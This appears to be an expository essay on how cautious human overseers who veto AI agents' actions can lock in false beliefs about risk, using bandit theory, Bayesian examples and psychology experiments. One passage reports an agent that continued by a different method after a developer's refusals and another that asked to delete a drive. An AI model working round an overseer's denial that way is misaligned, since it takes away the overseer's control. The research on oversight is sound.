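# How cautious overseers block the evidence that would correct their own false beliefs

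## Overseers, vetoes and learning from feedback

Many AI systems that act on someone's behalf must ask permission first. For example, a coding agent may ask before it deletes a file. The overseer is the person who can approve or block an action before the system carries it out, and a veto is a decision to block it. Vetoes prevent harm, but they also prevent anyone from observing what the blocked action would have done. An overseer who wrongly thinks an action is dangerous may therefore never see the evidence that would change her mind.

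Take an AI agent that proposes a faster way to migrate a company's records to a new database. Count a successful migration as a gain of 1 unit over the present method and a failed one as a loss of 20. The new method in fact fails 1% of the time. The overseer has never seen it run and puts the failure rate at about 10%. On her figures a run is worth

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 20 = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 units,

so she vetoes it. On the true figures it is worth

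0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.99 − 0.2 = +0.79 units.

With these stakes, a run has an expected value of 1 − 21p, where p is the probability of failure. Expected benefit equals expected harm when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is the break-even risk. The true failure rate is below this threshold, but her estimate of 10% is above it. Anyone who shared that estimate and her view of the stakes should also veto the run. But she learns nothing from a run she vetoed, so when the agent makes the same proposal next month, she vetoes it again.

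Another overseer makes the opposite error. She believes that a method fails 1% of the time when it actually fails 10% of the time, and she approves it. On average, the first failure comes on the tenth run, and she has only about a 12% chance of getting through twenty runs without one. She loses 20 units with each failure, but she finds out that the method fails more often than she believed.

| | True failure rate 1% | True failure rate 10% |
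|---|---|---|
| Believes 1%, approves | Gains 0.79 per run on average; mostly sees successes | Loses 1.1 per run on average; soon sees failures |
| Believes 10%, vetoes | Forgoes 0.79 per proposal; sees nothing | Avoids a loss of 1.1 per proposal; sees nothing |

The two cells in the bottom row look the same to the overseer. A veto is self-sealing when it rests on a false belief that survives because the veto prevents the observations that would correct it.

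The idea is older than AI oversight. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that people and organisations can look averse to risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked and drop what at first disappointed them. They called this the hot stove effect. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who pursue options they rate highly and avoid those they rate poorly will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell also proves that the bias remains when learners sample the poorly rated option less often instead of avoiding it entirely, so an overseer who occasionally allows the migration is still subject to it.

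### Exploration and the bandit problem

Statisticians and computer scientists study this situation as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines pulls one lever at a time and sees only what that machine pays. In the basic version described in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm picks one option, or "arm", in each round and collects a reward from a fixed distribution that it doesn't know. It learns nothing about the arms it didn't pick, so it needs some exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does. The alternative is exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on present information. If an algorithm always chooses arm 1, Slivkins asks, "how would it know if arm 2 is better?" In the migration case, arm 1 is the old method and arm 2 is the new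 one, so each veto amounts to choosing arm 1 again.

In some repeated choices, the chooser also sees the outcomes of the options they refused. This is called full feedback. For example, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that under full feedback, with payoffs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a learner can do no better than to pick the option with the best total so far. This greedy rule always chooses what currently looks best and never picks an option just to learn about it.

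The same rule can go badly wrong under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the outcome of the action it takes. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The greedy rule picks the first action indefinitely. Ignoring the second is sensible, since a thousand trials make it very unlikely to be better than the first. The third has a similar estimated success rate, about 0.4, but five trials are far too few to exclude a true rate above 0.6, and the greedy agent will probably never try it again. The damage therefore comes from combining the greedy rule with missing feedback. An overseer who vetoes whatever has a negative expected value on her current beliefs is in the same position.

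### Prior and posterior beliefs

To work out how much evidence would change the overseer's belief, we can compare her prior, which is her belief before the evidence arrives, with her posterior, which is her belief after it. For an action that either succeeds or fails, we can conveniently write either one as a Beta distribution, which treats a belief as a tally of imagined cases. With a imagined successes and b imagined failures, the density at each possible success probability θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and the expected failure rate is b/(a+b). The overseer's expected failure rate of 10% could come from 9 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure. Each real success adds 1 to a, and each real failure adds 1 to b.

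Russo and colleagues point out that the update changes only the tally for the action the agent took, so after a hundred vetoes the overseer's tally for the new migration is still 9 and 1.

Suppose she had approved instead. After n successes in a row, her estimate of the risk would be 1/(10 + n). Eleven successes would bring it to 1/21, exactly the break-even risk, and after a twelfth her own estimate would favour approval. A method that fails 1% of the time gets through twelve runs without a failure about 89% of the time. But by her initial estimate, committing to twelve runs means an expected loss of 13.2 units. If her initial 10% stood for 90 imagined successes and 10 imagined failures, she would need 111 successes in a row.

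By comparison, suppose an overconfident overseer's belief has the same weight of ten imagined cases, 9.9 successes and 0.1 of a failure, and the first failure comes on the tenth run. Her estimate of the failure rate rises to 1.1/20, or 5.5%, which is above the threshold for a veto, so she corrects her mistake and stops approving. She has lost 11 units overall, having gained nine and lost 20. The overseer who wrongly vetoes forgoes 0.79 units per proposal. Her total passes 11 units at the fourteenth proposal, and she still sees no evidence that she should stop vetoing.

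### Reward learning from approvals and vetoes

The error can spread from the overseer to the machine. In reward learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, corrections, approvals and vetoes, whereas older methods needed a programmer to specify the goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of feedback as a choice, sometimes implicit, among options. For example, someone watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. In their model, the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its reward.

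A veto fits the same mould. If v is the value of the proposed action compared with not acting, the model gives

P(veto) = 1 / (1 + e^(βv)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, an overseer vetoes an action worth −1.1 about 75% of the time and one worth +0.79 about 31% of the time. A system that starts undecided between those two values therefore reads one veto as evidence, at odds of roughly 2.4 to 1, that the migration is a bad idea. Jeon and colleagues write that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that what it was about to do has "a tragically low reward". That is a good inference when the person knows what was about to happen. Their model allows for people who choose carelessly. It has no term for somebody who chooses carefully on a false belief.

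Working tools already learn from refusals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that updates a small classifier after each decision by the developer. Three denials on one file make the agent more likely to check in about similar changes, while five approvals on another make it less likely to. Hedwig also runs approved changes through the project's tests and feeds past failures into the classifier. A denied change is never tested, so the classifier receives the denial but no test result. A denial does lead the agent to ask more often, which at least gives the developer more chances to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes models that predict a user's future decisions from past approvals and denials and generalise across similar actions. A mistaken fear about one migration could then affect how similar migrations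 are treated, though the proposal does allow learned preferences to decay with time.

### Risk belief and risk preference

An overseer's risk belief is how likely she thinks a bad outcome is. Her risk preference is how bad she considers that outcome, whatever its probability. Either can lead to a veto, but a failure rate can disprove only the belief.

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee write what a person will pay for a risky option as V − bR, where V is the option's return, R is how risky it seems to that person, and b is how heavily the person weighs risk. They asked students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland to price twelve financial gambles and judge how risky each one was. The Chinese students' prices were markedly less risk-averse than the Americans', mainly because they judged the gambles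 less risky. In all four countries, most people paid more for gambles they saw as less risky. So what looks like a difference in temperament can be a difference in perception. The parallel with overseers is loose, however, because the questionnaire gave the probabilities. The students differed over how risky a known gamble seemed, whereas the migration overseer is wrong about how often something happens.

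Choices alone cannot show whether an overseer holds a false belief about the risk or just minds the harm more. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) explains why, and decision theorists call this the identification problem. Dividing someone's probability for an outcome by some factor and multiplying the utility of that outcome by the same factor leaves every expected value unchanged. In the migration case, a second overseer might put the failure rate at 1% instead of 10% and the harm at 200 instead of 20. Her probability of success is then 99% instead of 90%, so her gain from success has to be 0.91 instead of 1 to compensate. The expected value is still 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. This overseer has the facts right but regards a failed migration as ten times worse, perhaps because the records are medical. She would make the same choice as the first overseer on every proposal that depends on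 these outcomes, so even a complete record of vetoes would not tell them apart. Proof that the failure rate is 1% would, because it would change only the first overseer's decision.

### Mistaken and justified vetoes

A veto is mistaken if the overseer would withdraw it on learning the true failure rate, and justified otherwise. It can be justified even when it rests on a false belief. If the migration had really failed 6% of the time, a run would have been worth 0.94 − 1.2 = −0.26 units, and she would have been right to block it despite overestimating the risk.

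Caution is often correct, and for some actions it has to come before any evidence. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a system trained by reward and penalty, known as reinforcement learning, usually learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar, unless it has prior knowledge. In their experiments, a human watched an agent learn each of three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every move towards an outcome that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over the blocking permanently. In two of the games, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. Agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them.

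The third game, Road Runner, also shows the asymmetry. An early classifier let the agent find a new way of dying. After seeing the deaths, the researchers spent twenty minutes correcting their labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty. If the labels had wrongly forbidden harmless moves, the researchers would have had no such warning, unless the labels forbade so much that the agent could not learn to play.

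Working programmers veto AI agents' actions for many kinds of reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about agents' permission requests. One interviewee's agent, supposedly confined to a safe environment, asked to delete the C drive, a request that anyone could justifiably refuse without a trial. Among survey respondents, 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files, 67% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. How often agents fail has little bearing on the last two of these responses.

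An agent also can't tell from a bare "deny" how much else is forbidden. The interviewee who met the C drive request also told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests during a debugging session, then watched the agent continue by a different method. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits behind their refusals. Approvals are hardly more reliable as evidence. Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit.

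Anyone who designs or judges a system under a cautious overseer should first use theorems to settle whether a veto can keep a false belief from being corrected. They should then use experiments to estimate how prone people are to this, and then check the record of actual vetoes. Next, they should interpret each veto and rule out risks that nobody should test by trial. Finally, they should design trials that the overseer can accept, and keep her informed while obeying her.

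## When a veto can keep a false belief alive for good

A greedy overseer, who considers only the next run, will block the database migration every time the agent proposes it. An overseer who looks further ahead might accept a likely loss now to find out whether the method is any good. Whether that makes sense depends on how firmly she holds her belief and how often she would use the method afterwards.

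### How much evidence would change her mind

Her belief in a 10% failure rate has the weight of 9 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure. Scored like real runs, at +1 for a success and −20 for a failure, these cases total −11 units. Each real run then adds 1 to the total or subtracts 20. Her estimate of a run's value is the total divided by the number of cases, real and imagined, so she starts to approve runs once the total rises above zero.

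Twelve clean runs in a row are enough to turn the balance positive. At the method's true failure rate of 1%, the balance rises by an average of 0.79 per run, so it takes about 15 runs (12/0.79) on average to turn positive.

A second overseer also estimates a 10% chance of failure, but her belief has the weight of 900 imagined successes and 100 imagined failures. Her account starts at −1,100, so she needs about 1,400 runs on average, which would take more than a century at one migration a month.

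The same calculation works for other stakes. If a success gains g and a failure loses L, the break-even risk of failure is g/(g + L). A belief worth a imagined successes and b imagined failures gives a starting balance of ag − bL, and the overseer vetoes the method if that balance is negative. The number of runs needed to reverse the veto is roughly the shortfall divided by the method's true average gain per run. If the true average gain is negative, the veto is justified and the balance does not tend to recover.

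The two overseers would give the same estimate of the failure rate, but they would differ on how likely the rate is to be below the break-even risk of 4.8%. On the first overseer's belief, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^9, which is 0.64 at p = 4.8%, so she sees a 36% chance that she is blocking a worthwhile method. The second overseer puts that chance below one in a billion. Her confidence may be justified, because if her thousand cases are real migrations by this method, the rate is almost certainly close to 10%. But if her confidence comes from stories about some other database, it will take a great deal of evidence to undo.

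### How many future uses justify a trial

Suppose the first overseer considers a simple plan: approve the method, and stop for good at the first failure. She can work out what the plan is worth from her own belief, without knowing the true failure rate. She gives the first run a 9/10 chance of success. After one success her tally is 10 out of 11, so she gives the second run 10/11, the third 11/12, and so on. Her chance of getting through n runs is the product

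9/10 × 10/11 × … × (8 + n)/(9 + n) = 9/(9 + n),

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. With N uses in prospect, the plan earns 1 unit for each success and loses 20 if a failure ever comes, so its expected value is

9/10 + 9/11 + … + 9/(9 + N) − 20 × N/(9 + N).

| Uses in prospect | Expected value of "try, and stop at the first failure" |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 |
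| 12 | −4.1 |
| 30 | −2.6 |
| 55 | +0.05 |
| 100 | +3.6 |
| 200 | +8.7 |

A permanent veto is worth zero, so the plan starts to beat it at 55 uses, which would take more than four and a half years at one migration a month. A better plan would continue after a failure that followed a long run of successes, but this would reduce the number of uses needed only slightly.

The expected loss is never more than about 4.1 units. With the same belief, she would expect to lose 13.2 units if she committed to twelve runs regardless of the results, so being free to stop early removes most of the expected loss. Over 55 uses, the plan gains about 34 units on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and loses about 11 if it is 10%.

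With only thirty uses ahead, however, the permanent veto is the better choice given the first overseer's beliefs, even though she sees a 36% chance that she is wrong. For the second overseer, no realistic number of uses is enough to justify checking, because she sees practically no chance of a good surprise.

Impatience has the same effect as a short horizon. Suppose the overseer expects to receive proposals forever but values each use slightly less than the one before. The plan still beats the veto at a discount of 1.5% per proposal, but not at 2%.

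### Why an overseer who plans ahead can still stop learning

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether optimal planning always uncovers the truth eventually. His example was a seller who does not know how demand responds to price and sees sales only at the price charged. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount his finding that optimal planning does not always uncover the truth when the seller chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits over an unlimited horizon. Even a seller who follows the best possible plan may settle permanently on the worse price without ever finding out that it is worse. Economists call this incomplete learning.

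The migration can go wrong in the same two ways. If an overseer discounts by 5% per proposal, her best choice, given her beliefs, is never to try the new method. An overseer who discounts by 1.5% tries it, but she stops if any of the first ten runs fails, because her estimate of the failure rate is then back at 10% or higher and she holds it more firmly than when she started. If the true failure rate is 1%, this happens about one time in ten. From then on she blocks a good method, even though she has made no error of reasoning.

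Later researchers showed that Rothschild's result did not depend on the details of his example. Easley and Kiefer in 1988 and Aghion and colleagues in 1991 allowed the seller much more general choices. Brezzi and Lai later extended the result to discounted bandit problems in general, where the optimal rule has some probability of dropping the best arm after finitely many tries.

Harrison and colleagues study a Bayesian but short-sighted seller, who charges whatever price maximises the expected profit from the next customer. In one of their examples, the seller does not know whether the probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing about which is true, even after a million customers. A short-sighted seller's prices can converge to such a point. A veto is uninformative in the same way, because the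 old migration method performs the same whether the new one fails 1% or 10% of the time. Harrison and colleagues also prove that a seller who always keeps some minimum distance from the uninformative price learns the true formula exponentially fast. Under two modified versions of the short-sighted policy, the seller's total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive.

An overseer can end up learning nothing without starting from a flat refusal. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) describe a chooser whose actions become gradually less informative. Near a critical belief she experiments only a little, so new results can hardly move her far from that belief but can easily bring her much closer. Her beliefs may then converge on it while she remains unsure of the truth. They prove that this can happen under an optimal plan even when the chooser gives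 the future some weight, though the proof covers only small weights. An overseer who responds to each doubt by approving a smaller test batch could get stuck in this way.

They also list simpler reasons why a single decision-maker may not experiment. A trial can have a minimum cost when options are discrete, and switching from one option to another can have a cost too. Both reasons apply to an overseer who can only approve or refuse a whole migration.

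The standard reply to Rothschild is that his result depends on discounting. In the same year, Gittins and Jones discovered a simple optimal rule for an unlimited, discounted future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) explains that one can calculate an index for each arm separately and always pick the arm with the highest. The index of an unfamiliar arm includes a bonus for what a trial might reveal, and this bonus grows as discounting weakens. Without any discounting, a trial sacrifices a finite amount of reward while a better choice brings gains forever, so following the rule means testing until one has identified the better arm.

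Jacko also distinguishes schools of thought by what they want from a bandit rule. The school that began with Robbins puts complete learning first, while the schools of Gittins and Berry trade learning against earnings, with the balance depending on the discount factor or the horizon. The reply to Rothschild is correct, but it helps only an overseer with an endless and undiscounted future. Most overseers have a budget year, a contract or a product that someone will eventually retire, so the relevant question is whether they have 55 uses left.

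### How often the greedy rule fails

Few people calculate an index before they answer a permission request, and the greedy rule probably describes their behavior better. For decades, researchers knew that the greedy rule failed in some simple examples, but they had no general theorem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) provided one for a sequence of people who each choose once between two options, after seeing all the earlier choices and their results.

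Their shortest proof concerns choosers whose shared prior is accurate, in the sense that the true values of the options really come from it. Put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the first option looks better than the second by a margin of Δ. Then with a probability of at least Δ, nobody ever tries the second option. The argument has three steps:

1. New evidence may move the estimated margin up or down, but on average it leaves the margin where it was. So if one stops the clock when somebody first tries the second option, or at the end if nobody does, the margin still averages Δ.
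2. A greedy chooser tries the second option only when the estimated margin has fallen to zero or below. Those histories therefore contribute nothing positive to the average.
3. The whole of Δ must come from histories in which nobody tried the second option. The margin can't exceed 1, so these histories must have a total probability of at least Δ.

If the margin is 0.3, for example, the second option has at least a 30% chance of never being tried. As long as the prior leaves every combination of values possible, the untried option is better in some of these cases, and the expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

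On this scale, the overseer's margin against the migration is 1.1/21, or about 0.05, so the theorem guarantees only a 5% chance that she never tries it, while the actual chance is 100%. The theorem allows for people switching to the alternative after disappointing results from their favourite, but she already knows what the old method is worth, so no result from it can disappoint her. A familiar and reliable fallback therefore makes lock-in more likely.

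More early data helps less than one might expect. Banihashem and colleagues also consider choosers who start with the same number of samples of each option and then always pick the option with the higher average so far. When the two options are close in value, the guaranteed minimum probability of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as much data only halves it.

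Temperament matters too, but not symmetrically. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, a pessimist rates each option at the bottom of its confidence interval, the range of values that the data make plausible. Given enough initial data, any degree of pessimism leaves a failure probability of the same order as neutral choice does, even though pessimists also rate the favourite lower. An optimist rates each option at the top of the interval, which favours options with few trials. Moderate optimism makes failure less likely but still possible, even when only a small fraction of people are optimists.

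In a team of reviewers, one member who gives unfamiliar methods the benefit of the doubt can therefore supply evidence to all the others. This works only if everyone sees every outcome and the optimist's approval is enough for a method to be tried. A team that requires unanimous approval gets no benefit, because its most pessimistic member decides.

Reviewers who serve for a fixed term have some reason to explore for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, examine whether this is enough. Each person in their model plans and makes a short series of choices optimally, then hands the full record to a successor. The options are two uncertain arms and a "skip" that gives no reward. They prove that failure still has a positive probability for any fixed series length, if each choice carries a small enough penalty and the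 person does not care about the order of the rewards. Their lower bound on this probability falls exponentially as the series gets longer, and how the true probability changes is an open question.

In the migration example, a reviewer with a twelve-month post expects twelve uses but would need about 55 to justify the trial. She vetoes it and passes her belief on unchanged to her successor, who makes the same calculation. Five such reviewers in a row have sixty uses between them, which is enough to justify the trial, but each of them vetoes it.

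### When approved cases supply the missing evidence

In all these examples, the overseer learns nothing about the actions she refuses from the ones she approves. Often the two are related, and a record of approved actions may contain the evidence that the veto withholds. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when such evidence keeps the greedy rule from failing, for any finite set of worlds the chooser might be in.

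Their test is whether the problem has what they call a decoy, a possible but false picture of the world in which an inferior option is the best choice and gives the same results as it does in reality. A chooser who adopts this picture picks the inferior option, gets exactly the results she expects, and has no reason to reconsider. If a decoy exists, the greedy rule has some probability of getting stuck on it permanently. Otherwise, the rule's average loss per decision shrinks to zero, but the problem is then so easy that any reasonable rule would achieve this too.

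The overseer's fear is a decoy because she believes that the new method fails 10% of the time and that the old method is best, while what she believes about the old method's results is accurate. Suppose she instead believed that nearly all the failures would come from a validation step that both methods share. She would then expect the old method to fail about as often, see that it doesn't, and give up her fear.

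Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of the standard bandit problems they examine. Failure is therefore typical in the sense that nearly every instance carries some risk of permanent failure from some starting data, though that risk may be very small. The theorem shows that lock-in can happen, but estimating how often it does requires other evidence.

A false belief is easier to correct when circumstances vary from one decision to the next. Suppose the risk of a migration is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the table's size, the age of its format and whether customers are using it during the copy. If the migrations vary enough, the overseer will approve some with each feature, learn each feature's weight, and be able to work out the risk of a combination she has always refused. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule succeeds in such a linear problem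 when the features of every option vary independently and in all directions, even if the variations are very small.

This rescue has three limits that matter for an overseer:

- The feared feature has to occur in something she approves. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case in which one option has a feature that no other option shares. A false picture that reverses the effect of this feature fits all the data from the other options, so it is a decoy. If the new migration method relies on a compression format that nothing else in the company uses, a varied record of other jobs will not help.
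- The proof requires variety in every option, and refusal is one of the options. If a veto always leads to the same uneventful result, it reveals no weights. An overseer who refuses every job therefore learns nothing from their variety.
- She needs a general rule that connects the cases. When the chooser knows only that similar cases have similar results, which researchers call a Lipschitz condition, decoys are again the common case even with varied circumstances. Someone who thinks "this job is a bit like that one" can always suppose that the refused cases are just different enough to be dangerous.

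The greedy rule can also work well when there are many options. The 2026 paper by Banihashem and colleagues cites earlier work in which the rule performs well because very many options are nearly as good as the best one. An overseer who receives proposals for two hundred migration methods can wrongly reject dozens and still find an excellent one among those she approves. Her false beliefs about the rejected methods remain, but they do the company little harm. When there is only one new method and one old one, a single wrong rejection leaves the company with the worse method.

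### When each veto weakens the next judgement

A veto can affect later decisions about unrelated proposals. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model an organisation that must accept or reject a new opportunity in each period. The opportunities' values are independent of one another. The organisation sees only a noisy signal of each, and by accepting one, it learns how to interpret later signals.

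One version of the model resembles an overseer judging an agent's proposals. A manager recommends projects, and the signal for each project is its true value plus the manager's own bias, which nobody knows. When the organisation accepts a project, it sees the outcome and learns something about the bias. When it rejects one, the manager leaves, a successor with a different bias takes over, and the organisation has to start learning again.

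Let k stand for how precisely the organisation knows the current bias. Each acceptance raises k, and a rejection returns it to its starting level. Suppose projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. To estimate a project's value, the organisation subtracts the bias it expects from the signal and multiplies the remainder by k/(k + 1). It therefore gives the signal little weight when k is small, and its estimates stay close to 0. As k grows, the estimates depend more on the signal and vary more from project to project.

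Meyer and Zwiebel separate two effects of this accumulated knowledge. The stock effect always favours acceptance, because an organisation that has learned a lot about its manager is reluctant to lose that knowledge and so accepts projects that look slightly worse. The precision effect can favour either acceptance or rejection. More variable estimates lead to more approvals when a project must look better than average to be approved, but to more rejections when a below-average project is already good enough.

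If a rejection is worth at least as much as accepting an average project, acceptances are self-reinforcing, meaning that an acceptance makes the next one more likely and a rejection makes it less likely. If a rejection is worth sufficiently less than that, acceptances become self-limiting, at least at some levels of knowledge. The organisation then starts out accepting nearly everything and grows more selective as it learns to recognise the bad projects.

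An organisation that ignores the future shows the size of the precision effect, because the stock effect then disappears. Let k start at 1 and rise by 1 with each acceptance:

| Value of a rejection | Chance of accepting just after a rejection | Chance after three acceptances in a row |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (average project is worse than rejecting) | 24% | 29% |
| −0.5 (average project is better than rejecting) | 76% | 71% |

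A cautious overseer belongs in the upper row because she thinks the typical proposal is worse than no action. Her vetoes make further vetoes somewhat more likely even if her beliefs about the average proposal are correct. One overseer could therefore seem stricter than another with the same standards for a while, only because their early cases differed.

This is a milder problem than a self-sealing veto. The chance of acceptance in the model never falls to zero, so a promising enough signal will eventually end a run of rejections. The model also assumes that the manager leaves after a rejection and the organisation loses everything it had learned. An overseer who vetoes an AI agent's proposal but keeps the agent retains what she knew about its reports, and misses only what she would have learned from one more result. The full effect would occur only if she did something like replace the agent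 after each veto.

Meyer and Zwiebel show that acceptances are self-reinforcing over a wider range of conditions when each one reveals little about the manager. If a single acceptance reveals almost everything, the stock effect vanishes because there is no stock to build up slowly. An overseer is thus at greater risk of long streaks of vetoes when the agent's results are hard to interpret and she needs many of them to learn how far to trust its proposals.

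### A checklist for lock-in

Four questions settle whether a particular veto could preserve a false belief indefinitely. The first can end the inquiry on its own.

1. Does refusal hide the outcome? If another team runs the same method and the overseer sees its results, her caution will correct itself without any approval from her. The same holds if the blocked migration runs on a realistic copy of the database.
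2. How firm is the belief? Ask the overseer how likely it is that the true failure rate lies below the break-even risk, and what experience her answer rests on. An answer of 36% means that a dozen clean runs could change her mind. An answer close to zero means that only a very long record could, and someone should check whether her experience really concerns this method.
3. How long is the horizon? Count the future uses that the person making the decision will care about, which may be far fewer than the organisation will have. If the method has several hundred uses ahead and each reviewer looks ahead only twelve, somebody with a longer view should decide whether to hold a trial.
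4. Do similar approved cases inform this one? Look for a picture of the world in which the veto is right and all the approved cases would have turned out just as they did. If the only such pictures involve a feature that no approved case has, that feature is what a trial needs to test.

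## How people learn about risks they usually refuse

The theorems concern overseers who follow a rule exactly. Real people forget, get curious and second-guess themselves, so a veto that could in theory preserve a false belief forever may last only a few months. To find out how often people keep false beliefs this way, experimenters show some participants the outcomes of the options they refused, hide those outcomes from others, and compare what the two groups come to believe.

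### How bad luck turns into a lasting fear

The overseer of the database migration feared the new method before she had seen it run, but experience can produce the same fear. Even if the method's true failure rate is only 1%, an overseer patient enough to try it has about a one in ten chance of an early failure that makes her stop for good. She then never sees the additional runs that would correct her belief.

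This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when people adapt slowly, respond imprecisely or remember unreliably. For example, an overseer who has half forgotten a failed run may approve another attempt. But these traits also make people stay longer with options that really are bad.

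Many overseers allow less of a certain kind of risk, and few refuse it entirely. Denrell works through an example of what allowing less does. A learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learners' final averages centre on −0.14, rather than the zero an unbiased process would give, and 59% of learners finish below zero.

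The bias arises because bad first impressions are followed by fewer samples, so they are diluted less than good ones. If the first two samples average +1, they add up to 2, and ten more samples worth zero on average bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more such sample brings the expected average only to −2/3. Denrell shows that the bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and disappears as samples accumulate.

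Careful reasoning doesn't remove the problem completely. Denrell proves that learners who update by Bayes' rule hold beliefs that are right on average. But when the payoffs and the prior both follow bell curves, more than half of these learners end up with beliefs below the prior average. The average stays right because a smaller number end up further above it.

Migration outcomes don't follow anything like a bell curve, which affects what overseers are likely to believe. Suppose many overseers each allow two trial runs, then ten more if both succeed but only one more if either fails. The true value of a run is 0.79 units, but the average value they observe is 0.69, so on average they underestimate it. Yet 89% of them see twelve successes in a row and conclude that a run is worth 1 unit, the full value of a success. The bias comes entirely from the 2% who had a failure in the first two runs,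 nearly all of whom finish with an average of −6. When failures are rare and very harmful, a few overseers develop very strong false fears through bad luck, while many others are slightly too confident.

### What happens when experimenters hide the outcomes

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had students play a computer game called BeanFest. In each round, the player sees a bean and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it adds or subtracts 10 points. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles, and no simple rule separates good from bad, so players have to learn which kinds to avoid.

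In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and learned a bean's value only if they accepted it. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Two explanations were plausible: bad outcomes might stick in the memory better, or players might wrongly reject good beans and never find out. The second experiment separated these explanations with 208 students. Half had contingent feedback as before, and the other half had full feedback, which also showed them what each rejected bean would have done. The gap between good and bad beans was large under contingent feedback and absent under full feedback. If the cause were that bad outcomes are more memorable, the gap should have appeared in both groups. Wording the instructions in terms of winning points or avoiding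 losses also made no difference.

Overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups, but players with hidden outcomes made more of their mistakes on the good beans. Someone who judged an overseer by her overall error rate could therefore miss the problem.

A later BeanFest experiment used stakes closer to an overseer's. Some players gained 2 points for a good bean and lost 10 for a bad one, while others gained 10 and lost 2. The first group accepted fewer beans (63% versus 73%) and showed a larger gap in learning. Across all players, those who accepted more beans had a smaller gap. A migration offers a gain of 1 unit against a possible loss of 20, so an overseer has even more reason to refuse and even less chance to learn.

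Fazio and colleagues also showed players new beans that lay halfway between known good and known bad ones. Players called about 57% of these bad, and this lean towards "bad" was equally strong with full feedback. An overseer who learns the truth about the actions she refused may therefore still be too suspicious of the next unfamiliar one.

This learning problem doesn't depend on human psychology. Fazio and colleagues describe a simulation in which a small neural network learned to tell the same good and bad beans apart. When it got feedback on every bean, it made no errors. When it got feedback only on the beans it accepted, it still recognised nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones.

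### How one bad case can condemn a whole category

In the migration example, a false fear can come from an unlucky failure. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that a false fear can also form without bad luck. They recruited 101 online workers to play beekeepers deciding whether to harvest honey from different hives. The bees differed in four features, such as stripes and number of legs, but only two of the features mattered. A hive was dangerous only if its bees had a particular combination of those two, as 4 of the 16 varieties did. Harvesting from a friendly hive paid 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and each variety always gave the same result.

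After 64 rounds, the players faced every variety again without feedback. Those who had seen outcomes only for hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen all the outcomes. The first group estimated on average that 35.8% of hives were dangerous and the second 28.2%, while the true figure was 25%. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant, but the difference in estimated danger falls just short of significance (p = 0.055).

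Many players with hidden outcomes had noticed only one of the two features that mattered. For example, a player stung by a striped, six-legged bee might avoid every striped bee from then on. She would avoid all the dangerous hives, but also an equal number of harmless ones. Following that rule perfectly gives 75% accuracy, close to what the group achieved. Afterwards, 23% of the players with hidden outcomes could name the right pair of features, compared with 40% of those with full feedback, though this difference is also marginal.

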